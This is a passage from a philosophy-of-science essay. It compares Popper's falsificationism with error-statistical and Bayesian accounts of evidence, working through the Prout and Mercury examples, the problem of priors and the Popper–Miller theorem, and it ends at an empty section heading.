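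In *Salmon on rational prediction*, Forrester applies this to the lift, an example from a reader. He says an unrefuted theory implies that jumping out of the window will hurt, so the idea that it will not hurt conflicts with that theory and is refuted. But the rival law is also unrefuted and conflicts with the usual one, so by the same reasoning the usual law would be refuted too. To rule out the window, the woman has to prefer one law to the other, which raises Salmon's question again.

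Miller concedes that critical rationalism has "no well developed account of practical decision making". He imagines someone with a headache who can take aspirin, which has worked before, or mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which nobody has tried. Under critical rationalism, the lack of testing is not by itself a reason to reject the macaroons, though Miller suspects that biochemistry rules them out.

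Miller finds it harder to explain why someone should choose aspirin over macaroons when people have tried both, and aspirin has cured 99 per cent of headaches and macaroons 2 per cent. These percentages imply nothing about today's headache, which may be one of the 2 per cent. Miller suggests an answer based on insurance. A traveller who insures her suitcase against loss can plan as if it will arrive, because the insurer will pay if it does not. She could instead insure against its arriving and plan as if it will get lost, but that would cost far more because most suitcases arrive. So a prudent person chooses the cheaper policy and assumes that the more frequent outcome will occur. Miller admits to "grave doubts" about this argument and asks his audience to tell him what is wrong with it. One flaw is that it still relies on induction by the insurers, who set their premiums by expecting past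 frequencies to continue.

None of these replies gives the woman a reason to expect the lift to be safer unless we also assume that past performance is a guide to the future. That is a serious defect in Popper's account, because people use science to make such decisions all the time. But Salmon did not show that inductivists can do better. He asked for a vindication of Popper's rule, but Reichenbach's vindication of induction applied equally to endless other rules. Inductivists can at least say openly that they expect the future to resemble the past in certain ways, while Popper has to recommend acting as if it will while denying that he has any reason to expect it.

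### Mayo's error rates

Mayo keeps Popper's emphasis on severe tests but accepts that passing one is evidence for a claim. On her account, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the procedure would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. Such a result entitles people to rely on the claim, which is how Mayo understands induction.

Popper had considered a requirement of this kind. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he asks whether a result can support a theory only when it would not occur if the theory were false. He decided that this was too strong, because Newton's theory implies that Neptune is where Galle found it, but so does Einstein's, which contradicts Newton's. He therefore required only that the result be improbable given background knowledge. Mayo keeps the stronger requirement, stated in terms of probability, and applies it to claims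 modest enough to meet it.

Suppose measurements like those on Principe scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3 arcseconds. If starlight bent by 0.87 arcseconds, a result of 1.61 or more would turn up less than once in a hundred times. The claim that the deflection is greater than 0.87 has therefore passed with a severity of over 0.99. The claim that it is greater than 1.5 has passed with a severity of only about 0.64, because a true value of 1.5 would give 1.61 or more about 36% of the time. General relativity as a whole has not passed a severe test, since another theory of gravity that also implied 1.75 would fit the photographs equally well.

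Severe testing gives people a reason to act on many practical claims, such as that a bridge will carry a certain load. It also explains why one successful prediction does not establish a whole theory. But it does not refute the law that changes at midnight, because no test today would reveal the change. Mayo can say that the usual law has not passed a severe test on this point either, though then neither the engineer nor the woman on the tenth floor has quite the evidence she needs. They must also assume that what their tests showed will continue to hold.

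Miller's position rules out Mayo's account, because he denies that arguments or tests can produce positive evidence to any degree. His remark about headaches also applies to error rates. If a procedure gives a wrong result once in a hundred times, nothing follows about whether today's result is wrong. An advocate of error rates can reply that this inference isn't needed, because a low error rate is a good reason to trust the result. Miller does not recognise reasons of that sort, so the disagreement is again about whether anything short of proof can support a claim.

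Bayesians accept that tests provide evidence but say that the probability of a claim after a test depends on how probable it was beforehand, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 1 per cent of healthy people. If a patient tests positive, the claim that she is ill has passed a test that it would have failed 99 times in 100 had it been false. But among 1,000 people there will be about one true positive and ten false ones, so her chance of being ill is only about 9 per cent.

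Bayesians also object that Mayo's severity depends on results that nobody obtained. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. If she had planned to toss it twelve times, a fair coin would give at least nine heads about 7 per cent of the time. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, a fair coin would need at least twelve tosses only about 3 per cent of the time. Most Bayesians think the tosses give the same evidence about the coin whichever plan she had. Mayo thinks the plan matters, because some plans lead to wrong conclusions more often than others. For example, an experimenter who keeps tossing until the results look impressive will eventually get such results even from a fair coin.

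Mayo replies that the frequency of a disease in the population does not change how well the test probed this patient's case. That may be true, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know about the 9 per cent. Her doctor can calculate it from the number of people who have the disease. A Bayesian cannot count how many theories of gravity are true, so the same calculation for general relativity needs a prior probability from some other source.

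## Bayesian confirmation: how evidence changes the probability of a theory

For Bayesians, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so a physicist can give general relativity a probability without counting theories of gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two rules for degrees of belief. The first is that a person's degrees of belief at any one time must obey the mathematics of probability, so the probabilities of a claim and its denial, for instance, must add up to 1. The second is that when new evidence arrives, the person should give probability zero to every possibility it excludes and scale up the others in proportion until they add up to 1 again. Bayes' theorem gives the probability a theory has after this update.

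The bold theory that scored 0.83 and 0.05 under Popper's formula for corroboration has a prior of 0.01 and entails the result *e*, so P(*e*|*h*) = 1. If the result was surprising, with P(*e*) = 0.1, the posterior is 0.01/0.1 = 0.10, so the theory is still probably false. If the result was expected, with P(*e*) = 0.9, the posterior is 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. Bayesians therefore agree with Popper that a surprising success counts for much more than an expected one, but they think such a success makes the theory more probable, which he denied.

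The expected result also raised the theory's probability slightly. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* states that observing a result always raises a theory's probability if the theory and background knowledge together entail the result, and neither the theory nor the result had a probability of 0 or 1 beforehand.

The same calculation is often easier with odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the old odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. A prior of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. In the surprising case, the result has a probability of about 0.091 if the theory is false, so the Bayes factor is 11 and the odds become 11 to 99, or 1 to 9. In the expected case the Bayes factor is only 1.11.

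A theory is refuted when P(*e*|*h*) = 0, which makes its posterior probability zero however high the prior was. But scientists can seldom be certain that a conflicting report is correct. Suppose an astronomer thinks a report has one chance in 1,000 of turning up by mistake if a theory is true, and an even chance of turning up if it is false. The report would then lower the theory's probability from 0.9 to about 0.02. This calculation allows for Reichenbach's objection that a refutation can only be as probable as the evidence behind it.

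### The cost of being adjustable

Suppose one theory entails that a quantity is 43, while another allows any whole number from 1 to 100 and favours none. A measurement then gives 43. Both theories fit this result, but it was certain under the first and had a probability of 1/100 under the second, so the Bayes factor is 100 in favour of the first. Bayesians find the likelihood of an adjustable theory by averaging over all its possible settings, including the many that fit the result badly. A theory that allows almost any result therefore gains little support from the one observed.

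Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, applies this to Mercury. Nobody knew Vulcan's mass or distance from the Sun, so Costa represents the shift it might cause in Mercury's orbit by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds per century. The unexplained shift was 43 arcseconds per century, with an error of about 0.5. Einstein's theory predicts 43 without any adjustment. By Costa's figures, the measurement is about 400 times as probable under Einstein's theory as under Newton's theory with Vulcan, although someone could choose a mass for Vulcan that fits equally well.

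Costa then adds the failed searches for Vulcan, treating them as a measurement that put its effect at zero, give or take 5 arcseconds. This raises the factor above 10<sup>17</sup>. The exact figure is not reliable, because it depends on a guess about how thorough the astronomers were. With an uncertainty of 10 arcseconds instead of 5, the same calculation would give a factor of about two million, which is still overwhelming.

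An adjustable assumption can also be worth its cost. To compare the hypothesis that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus with the hypothesis that the discrepancies were random errors, Costa uses this Bayes factor, which comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes:

B = exp[½ *z*² λ/(1 + λ)] / √(1 + λ)

Here *z* measures how closely the discrepancies follow the pattern a planet would produce, and λ measures how much the planet's influence can vary relative to the errors of observation. The divisor is the penalty for adjustability, and it equals 10 when λ = 99. The Bayes factor is then 0.16 if *z* = 1, which counts against the planet, and about 24,000 if *z* = 5.

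Costa concludes that the orbit of Uranus never endangered Newton's theory. But both hypotheses in this calculation assume Newton's law, so although the calculation gives a Newtonian good reason to look for a planet, it doesn't compare Newton's law with another law of gravity.

### Prout's hypothesis

When a prediction fails, the same method can divide the blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions, which logic alone cannot do. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that hydrogen is the building block of all the other elements, which implied that their atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of the predicted 36, and Prout and his supporters blamed the measurements.

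The philosopher Jon Dorling worked out a Bayesian treatment of such cases in 1979, and Howson and Urbach (2005), in *Scientific reasoning*, argue that it makes sense of what these chemists did. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) reports the figures from their 1989 edition. Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and the assumption that the measurements were accurate enough a prior of 0.6. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Their results follow if the measured value for chlorine was twice as probable if Prout was right and the measurements were inaccurate as it was if Prout was wrong. This is plausible, because if Prout was right, inaccurate measurements would scatter around 36.

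| Prout's hypothesis | Measurements | Prior | Relative probability of 35.83 | Prior × relative probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Inaccurate | 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| False | Accurate | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| False | Inaccurate | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.82, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The probability of Prout's hypothesis has fallen only from 0.9 to 0.88, while the probability that the measurements are accurate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.07. The measurements can now be accurate only if Prout was wrong, which these chemists thought unlikely. If they had started with a probability of 0.7 for Prout's hypothesis, it would have fallen to 0.65, and the probability that the measurements are accurate would have fallen to 0.21.

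The Belgian chemist Jean Stas decided by the middle of the century that Prout's law was an illusion, and the same arithmetic can make sense of his conclusion. If a chemist is 99 per cent sure of the measurements and gives Prout's hypothesis a starting probability of 0.9, the evidence lowers it to about 0.15. Stas was right about the law. Chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, which chemical methods could not separate.

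*The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists believed Prout's hypothesis because of measurements made with similar techniques. If those techniques were poor, the hypothesis also lost much of its support. This is a good objection to treating the theory and the measurements as independent, and 0.88 is probably too high as a result. A Bayesian could repeat the calculation without that assumption, but would need more numbers that nobody recorded.

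### Why the auxiliary assumption takes the blame

Dorling's own example was the Moon, which seemed to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had apparently derived the effect from Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant that the same observations conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter.

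Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and this assumption 0.6. Laplace's apparent success would have raised the theory to 0.996. The failure lowers the theory only to 0.897, but it lowers the assumption to 0.003. The assumption still loses far more when it starts out more probable than the theory. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, swaps the priors and finds that the theory falls only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the assumption falls from 0.9 to 0.07. The theory loses so little because hardly any rival to it would have explained the Moon's motion either. Dorling gives the rivals that would have explained it only 2 per cent of the probability of all the alternatives to Newton. In the social sciences, Dorling adds, it is usually easy to find a rival that predicts the awkward result, so a failed prediction lowers the theory's probability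 much more.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, replies that this reconstructs a decision without showing that it was correct. Scientists whose degrees of belief in the theory and the assumption were swapped would reach the opposite verdict. Dorling's swapped priors weaken this objection, because they show that such scientists would also have to disagree about how well the rivals explain the Moon, which can be argued about in public. Mayo's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a probability of 0.003 for the assumption means that tidal friction or something like it is almost certainly at work, though nobody has yet tested for it. Mayo would conclude only that the astronomers had no grounds for blaming Newton, and would wait for evidence about the tides before blaming anything else.

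### Falsification as elimination

Costa concludes from the cases of Neptune and Mercury that scientists reject a theory when it makes the data vastly less probable than some rival does. Logical contradiction is only the extreme case. A test is severe when the same result has very different probabilities under the rival theories. An assumption is ad hoc when it needs such fine tuning that the average likelihood falls. Costa presents this as the mathematics that Popper's philosophy lacked.

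This version keeps much of Popper's advice, including to prefer risky predictions and avoid ad hoc assumptions. But Costa drops Popper's claim that evidence cannot support a theory. The probabilities of the listed theories add up to 1, so when one theory loses probability, the others together gain the same amount. If three theories start at 1/3 each, and an observation eliminates one while being equally probable under the other two, each of those rises to 1/2. Costa calls the process "eliminative rather than confirmatory", but here eliminating one theory is the same as confirming the others.

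Costa also makes every rejection depend on a rival theory. Popper allowed scientists to keep using a failing theory until they had a better one, but he thought a reproducible counterexample falsified it even if nobody had an alternative. In Costa's scheme, a theory with no listed rival keeps a probability of 1, however badly it predicts, unless the data are strictly impossible under it.

### Where the priors come from

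Bayes' theorem does not settle how confident someone should be that the next raven will be black after seeing 100 ravens, all black, because the answer also depends on the probabilities they started with. Someone who starts by treating every possible sequence of black and non-black ravens as equally probable will answer 1/2, and would still answer 1/2 after a million black ravens. Someone who starts by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally probable will answer 101/102. Both people are coherent and spread their beliefs evenly over the possibilities, but only the second person's prediction changes with the ravens observed.

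Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians add that people should spread their belief evenly over the possibilities when they have no reason to favour one, but as the ravens show, they then have to decide which set of possibilities to use. The same difficulty arises with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. The probability that the side is less than 2 centimetres is 1/3 if we spread belief evenly over lengths, and 1/5 if over areas. Harold Jeffreys and Jaynes looked for priors that do not depend on such choices, and their method gives 1/2 for the square. The method works when a problem has a clear symmetry, but it is hard to see what symmetry would play that role for theories of gravity.

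The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Bayesians who choose priors by looking ahead to the conclusions they would lead to as evidence comes in. Some want priors under which the theory that best explains the evidence ends up most probable. Others want priors under which the true hypothesis would eventually become most probable if evidence kept accumulating. These are sensible aims, but Hume could ask why good explanations should tend to be true, and a promise about the long run does not settle what to believe now.

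### Convergence and its limits

Subjective Bayesians reply that priors matter less as evidence comes in. Suppose one physicist gives a theory a prior of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, and that six independent results are each ten times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Their probabilities for the theory rise to 0.999999 and 0.999. Mathematicians have proved more general theorems in which people with different priors must be certain that their opinions will merge as they share more evidence.

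The theorems put no limit on how long convergence takes, and they concern what people expect given their own beliefs, which may not happen. They also help only where evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses. The usual law of falling bodies and the law that changes at midnight both entail everything anyone has observed, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. If the woman on the tenth floor starts out thinking the usual law ten times as probable, she will still think so at 11.59 p.m. If she had started with the opposite opinion, she would have kept it too and left by the window. Bayesians can therefore justify her choice of the lift only by appealing to her prior.

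Convergence also fails if the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that a Bayesian's beliefs then settle on whichever of these hypotheses come closest to the data, and may swing between two of them for ever. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time. After 400 tosses she has 210 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin. If she started with even odds, Bayes' theorem now gives her odds of more than 3,000 to 1 on the 60 per cent hypothesis, which is false. A later run of tails could make her almost as sure of the 40 per cent hypothesis.

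### Evidence already known

Einstein's success with Mercury raises another difficulty, because astronomers already knew the figure he explained. If someone is certain of *e*, then P(*e*) = 1 and P(*h*|*e*) = P(*h*), so the evidence cannot raise the theory's probability. Yet physicists rightly counted the Mercury result as strong evidence for Einstein's theory. The American philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. Popper's formula for corroboration has the same defect, since it gives a score of zero when P(*e*) = 1 and the theory entails *e*.

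One reply is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who did not know it. Costa's calculation for Mercury tacitly does this by treating the 43 arcseconds as a result that might have come out differently. But it is hard to say what an astronomer of 1915 would have believed about gravity without knowing about Mercury's anomalous precession, because people had spent half a century building theories around it.

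Daniel Garber and others developed another reply in 1983. They argued that Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implies the 43 arcseconds, and that learning this logical fact could raise the theory's probability. But the ordinary rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so nobody who followed them perfectly could discover one. John Earman added the case of a physics student who first hears of general relativity when she is told that it explains Mercury's orbit. She never has a lower degree of belief in that logical fact, so she has nothing to update on, yet she rightly becomes less confident in Newton's theory.

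The better reply seems to be to ask what someone would have believed without the evidence. This makes the probability vague, but it explains why Mercury's orbit counted as evidence.

### Theories nobody has thought of

To calculate P(*e*), one needs the probability of the evidence if the theory is false. For the eclipse of 1919, that includes the probability that starlight would bend by 1.75 arcseconds under some theory of gravity that nobody has invented. No one can calculate that probability, and it is also unclear how much prior probability to reserve for such theories. Abner Shimony advised giving known hypotheses fairly low priors for this reason, whereas Dorling's 0.9 for Newton leaves only 0.1 for all alternatives combined, known and unknown.

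Shimony and Salmon suggested giving up unconditional probabilities for theories and keeping only probabilities on the assumption that one of the theories under consideration is true. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn worked out the details in 2016. If a physicist thinks theory B is twice as probable as theory A and knows of no others, A has a probability of 1/3 on the assumption that one of the two is true. If someone then invents theory C, and the physicist thinks it is as probable as A and B together, A's probability falls to 1/6, while the ratio of A to B stays the same.

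This explains how a new idea can damage an old theory without any new evidence, as happens with Earman's student. But it also means that nobody can say a theory is probably true, only that it is more probable than its known rivals. Popper's followers similarly prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's but claim no reason to rank it above future theories. Earman objected that people who have to make decisions need probabilities that do not depend on such an assumption. Leonard Savage had already suggested a possible answer, that people often make a decision manageable by relying on a simplifying assumption. They do, but the simplification may mislead them if none of the listed theories is right.

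### Bayesian models under test

The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi use Bayesian methods every day but reject the idea that science consists of raising and lowering the probabilities of theories. They say everyone in their field knows that every model is false, so there is little point in calculating the probability that one is true. They use Bayes' theorem to fit a model's adjustable quantities to the data. Then they simulate many new datasets from the fitted model and check whether these look like the real data.

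The woman with the coin could have avoided her mistake this way. If the coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, a series of 400 tosses would give about 240 heads, and 210 or fewer only about once in 700 series. The data that produced odds of 3,000 to 1 in favour of her hypothesis also show that something is badly wrong with it, and she doesn't need another hypothesis to see this.

Gelman had a similar experience in a study of American voters. The researchers first assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs showed that this model did not fit, so they let the effect vary and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The first model's failure led to this finding, and they had no rival model when it failed. Gelman and Shalizi say that physicists were in the same position around 1900,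 when it was clear that some part of Newtonian physics had to be given up, though relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. These cases are evidence against Costa's view that rejecting a theory always requires a rival.

They treat the prior as another assumption of the model that may be wrong, not as a report of anyone's beliefs. This removes much of the worry about where priors come from. It also brings back Popper's difficulty with probability statements, because someone has to decide which features of the data to check and how poor a fit to tolerate.

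Gelman and Shalizi describe the anti-inductivist view as "pretty much right". But they also say that when severe tests fail to find a fault in a model, the conclusions drawn from it become more credible. Popper could not have accepted that claim, and it puts them closer to Mayo.

### Whether Bayesians are justificationists

Bayesians give reasons for their rules. Suppose a gambler gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial 0.30. She would then consider $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens. Many Bayesians conclude that degrees of belief ought to be coherent. Others find it odd to judge beliefs by betting losses, and argue that for any incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set that is certain to be closer to the truth.

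Coherence is a weak constraint, however. Russell's lunatic who thinks he is a poached egg can be coherent if he starts with a high enough prior and explains away his arms and legs. Subjective Bayesians can call him unusual but not irrational. In *Hume's Problem*, Howson accepts that Hume's argument has no flaw, which fits his own view that nobody should expect logic to supply its own premises.

Subjective Bayesians let people start from opinions that nothing supports. In this they resemble Popper, who did not ask where a conjecture came from. They are justificationists only about how opinions should change, because they hold that evidence gives people a reason to believe some theories more strongly than before. Objective Bayesians also want to justify the starting opinions, but so far they have succeeded only in simple cases.

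A critical rationalist could accept all the mathematics and still deny that it supports any theory. If the bold theory's prior of 0.01 was a guess, its posterior of 0.10 is a guess too, although anyone who accepts the prior and the likelihoods has to accept the posterior.

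## Popper's arguments that evidence cannot make a theory probable

Popper called posterior probabilities guesses, and he also tried to prove from the mathematics of probability that evidence cannot make a universal law probable. Bayesians accept most of the algebra in his proofs but reject some of the premises.

### Whether every law has probability zero

In 1774 Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. He imagined someone who starts by treating every possible long-run frequency of sunrises as equally probable. After *n* sunrises in *n* days, this person should give the next sunrise a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula John Venn later called the rule of succession. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) quote Laplace's figures in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. He assumed that history began 5,000 years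 ago, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 on the next one. He added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise would be far more confident.

On the same assumptions, the probability that the next *m* trials will all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 successes, the probability is 0.999 that the next trial will succeed, about 0.5 that the next 1,000 all will, and about 0.001 that the next million all will. A universal law covers infinitely many cases, so its probability is 0, and no number of successes will raise it. The British philosopher C. D. Broad showed this in 1918, as Lee and Pawitan recall in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020).

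Popper had another argument that a law has zero probability, which the philosopher Bruce Langtry sets out. Suppose that every instance of a law has the same probability, say 0.99, and that the instances are independent, meaning that none affects the probability of another. Then the probability that 1,000 instances all hold is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000, and this probability shrinks towards zero as the number of instances grows.

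Whiting (2012), in *Problems with Popper*, objects that if all events were independent, anything could happen from one moment to the next. Assuming independence also presupposes what Popper wanted to prove, because it means that the black ravens already seen do not affect the probability that the next one is black. Popper replied that any connection between the cases would be a factual assumption, which logic cannot supply. That is true, but logic cannot establish that the cases are unconnected either.

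Laplace did not assume independence. He gave a universal law zero probability because he spread the prior evenly over the infinitely many frequencies between 0 and 1, which gives each exact frequency, including 1, a probability of zero. As Lee and Pawitan explain, Jaynes compared this prior to the opinion of someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and who therefore already knows that the law is false.

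In 1939 Jeffreys avoided the problem by giving the law a prior of 1/2 and spreading the other half evenly over the frequencies below 1. If the law has a prior of *c*, its probability after *n* successes is *c*/[*c* + (1 − *c*)/(*n* + 1)].

| Successes so far | Next success (Laplace) | Law (Laplace) | Law (prior 0.01) | Law (prior 0.5, Jeffreys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
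| 10 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.910 | 0.999 |

Someone who gives the law only one chance in 100 will therefore think it 91 per cent probable after 1,000 successes. This prior is consistent with the rules of probability. Howson made the point against Popper in a 1973 paper, "Must the Logical Probability of Laws Be Zero?", while working in the department Popper had founded. BSPS's *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, an obituary, describes him as immune to the appeal of the ideas that dominated the department.

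The dispute resumed in 2006, when Gabriele Contessa's *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* challenged two of the three assumptions in what he took to be Popper's main argument. Rowbottom (2006) replied in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* that Popper's target was the view, distinct from Bayesianism, that a hypothesis's degree of confirmation is its logical probability, meaning a probability that logic alone fixes. On this reading, Popper needed to show only that some laws have zero logical probability on any finite evidence, and Rowbottom gave an example from Newtonian mechanics.

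This is a better argument, and it applies to Carnap, whose inductive logic gave every universal law a probability of zero in an infinite universe. *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (Holm, 2013) proposes a correction to Carnap's method that lets laws have positive probabilities. Subjective Bayesians do not need this correction, because they never claimed that their priors came from logic.

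Exact laws are still a difficult case. Newton's law of gravitation has an exponent of exactly 2, and Asaph Hall considered 2.00000016. A physicist who spreads her belief evenly over all the exponents in some range gives exactly 2 a probability of zero, but she can become confident that the exponent is very close to 2. Even on Laplace's prior, 1,000 successes make it 99.996 per cent probable that the long-run frequency of success is above 0.99, which is as good as a law for most practical purposes.

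Lee and Pawitan prefer to avoid priors. Their measure gives complete confidence in the law after a single sunrise, which is much too quick and more extreme than the result from Jeffreys's prior.

If these replies are right, Popper showed only that with some priors, no evidence can make a law probable. But a prior of zero is as consistent as a prior of 0.01, so the 0.91 depends on the choice of prior as well as on the 1,000 successes.

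### The Popper–Miller theorem

In 1983 Popper tried a different approach, which allows laws to have positive probabilities. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, argued that even when evidence makes a theory more probable, none of the increase is inductive. Their argument, which filled two pages of *Nature*, runs as follows:

1. The support that *e* gives to a claim is the change it makes to the claim's probability. For a theory *h*, this is P(*h*|*e*) − P(*h*).
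2. Any theory *h* is logically equivalent to two claims joined together, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not-*e*". The support for *h* is the sum of the support for each.
3. "*h* or *e*" follows from *e*, so its probability rises to 1. Its support is 1 − P(*h* or *e*), which is never negative.
4. Once *e* is known, "*h* or not-*e*" is true only if *h* is, so its probability becomes P(*h*|*e*). Beforehand, it would have been false only if *e* were true and *h* false, so its probability was 1 − P(*e*)(1 − P(*h*|*e*)). Subtracting the old probability from the new one gives −(1 − P(*h*|*e*))(1 − P(*e*)), which is never positive.
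5. "*h* or not-*e*" is the part of *h* that goes beyond the evidence. So evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it, and nearly always counts against it.

Suppose someone draws one of ten tickets numbered 1 to 10. Let *h* be "the number is 1 or 2" and *e* be "the number is 5 or lower". Then P(*h*) = 0.2, P(*e*) = 0.5 and *h* entails *e*.

| Claim | Tickets that make it true | Before *e* | After *e* | Support |
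|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| *h* or *e* | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| *h* or not-*e* | 1, 2, 6 to 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| It is 3 or lower | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The support for the two parts, +0.5 and −0.3, adds up to the +0.2 for *h*. The probability of "*h* or not-*e*" falls because tickets 6 to 10 would have made it true, and the evidence has ruled them out.

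The dispute is about step 5. Popper and Miller defended it on the grounds that "*h* or not-*e*" is the weakest claim that yields *h* when added to *e*, and that it shares no consequences with *e* except tautologies. Richard Jeffrey rejected the step in a letter to *Nature* the following year. The usual objection is that many consequences of a theory follow only from *e* and "*h* or not-*e*" together. One of them is "It is 3 or lower", which goes beyond the evidence, since the evidence leaves tickets 4 and 5 open, but which the evidence still makes more probable. Likewise, by Laplace's rule, observing 100 black ravens raises the probability that the next raven is black from 0.5 to 0.99, although its color can't be deduced from theirs.

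Colin Howson and Allan Franklin wrote in 1994 that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" step 5, according to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*. In 1987, Popper and Miller had accepted the facts in such examples but answered that evidence raises a claim's probability only if the two share some deductive consequence. That is correct. In this example, "it is 3 or lower" and *e* both imply that the ticket is 5 or lower. But, as Intellectual Mathematics objects, this is a different theorem and does not show that the whole increase is deductive.

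Popper and Miller also challenged their critics to find a better way to separate out the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that this challenge begs the question. If the support for the two parts must add up to the support for *h*, and the deductive part must gain at least as much as *h*, then the other part cannot gain anything, however one measures support. Support does not generally pass from a theory to its consequences, so the second requirement does not follow from the fact that "*h* or *e*" is a consequence of *h*. Michael Redhead pointed out in 1985 that the theorem itself contains a counterexample, since *h* gains 0.2 while its consequence "*h* or not-*e*" loses 0.3.

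Donald Gillies defended Popper and Miller in 1986 without relying on step 5. He argued that "*h* or *e*" follows from *e*, so the support *e* gives it must be purely deductive, and any inductive support must be in the other part, where it is negative. Burke Townsend criticised the idea of a deductive part in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989). If *h* is "the ticket is 10", which the evidence refutes, the probability of "*h* or *e*" still rises from 0.6 to 1, so on Gillies's account the evidence gives deductive support of 0.4 to a theory it has refuted. I. J. Good was suspicious of the argument for much the same reason.

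Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, made what seems to be the clearest objection to Gillies's premise. Deduction explains why "*h* or *e*" ends up with a probability of 1, but the size of the increase also depends on the statement's initial probability. Eells describes two cases with the same logical relations between theory and evidence but different levels of support, which logic alone therefore cannot explain. In both cases, "*h* or not-*e*" loses 0.2. But "*h* or *e*" gains 0.3 in one case and only 0.1 in the other, so the evidence raises the theory's probability by 0.1 in the first case and lowers it by 0.1 in the second.

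Isaac Levi agreed with Popper and Miller that a change in probability does not measure inductive support, but for a different reason. Given *e*, the claims *h* and "*h* or not-*e*" are either both true or both false, so he thought *e* should support them equally. Bayesians can reply that both claims end up with a probability of 0.4 and differ only in their initial probabilities. This is a good reason to distinguish a theory's probability from how much a piece of evidence has changed it, but not to conclude that evidence changes nothing.

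In *Critical Rationalism vs. Inductive and Subjective Interpretations of Probability*, Kelly uses the theorem to argue that degrees of confidence are not probabilities. He thinks anyone who becomes more confident of a theory should become more confident of everything it implies. He also finds it contradictory for the same evidence to raise someone's confidence both in *h* and in a claim incompatible with *h*. But this happens whenever people rule something out. For example, someone who learns that the ticket is 5 or lower should become more confident that it is 1 or 2, and also more confident that it is 3, 4 or 5.

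Martin and colleagues take the theorem more seriously than most Bayesians do, and propose a measure of support that it does not apply to. They give each basic hypothesis a "possibility" between 0 and 1, which they calculate without a prior, much as statisticians calculate a p-value. The possibility of a broader hypothesis is the highest possibility among the basic hypotheses it covers, and its support is 1 minus the possibility of its denial. After ten successes in ten trials, for example, the highest possibility for any success rate of 0.9 or below is 0.42, so the claim that the rate is above 0.9 has a support of 0.58.

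On this measure, "*h* or not-*e*" has the same support as *h* once *e* is known, so *e* can increase its support. But because success rates just below 1 remain fully possible, the law that every trial will succeed gets no support, a result Popper would not have minded.

If the critics are right, as they seem to be, the theorem shows that evidence can make a theory more probable while making some of its consequences less probable. It leaves open whether evidence can raise the probability of claims about things nobody has observed.

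### Rivals that predict the same evidence

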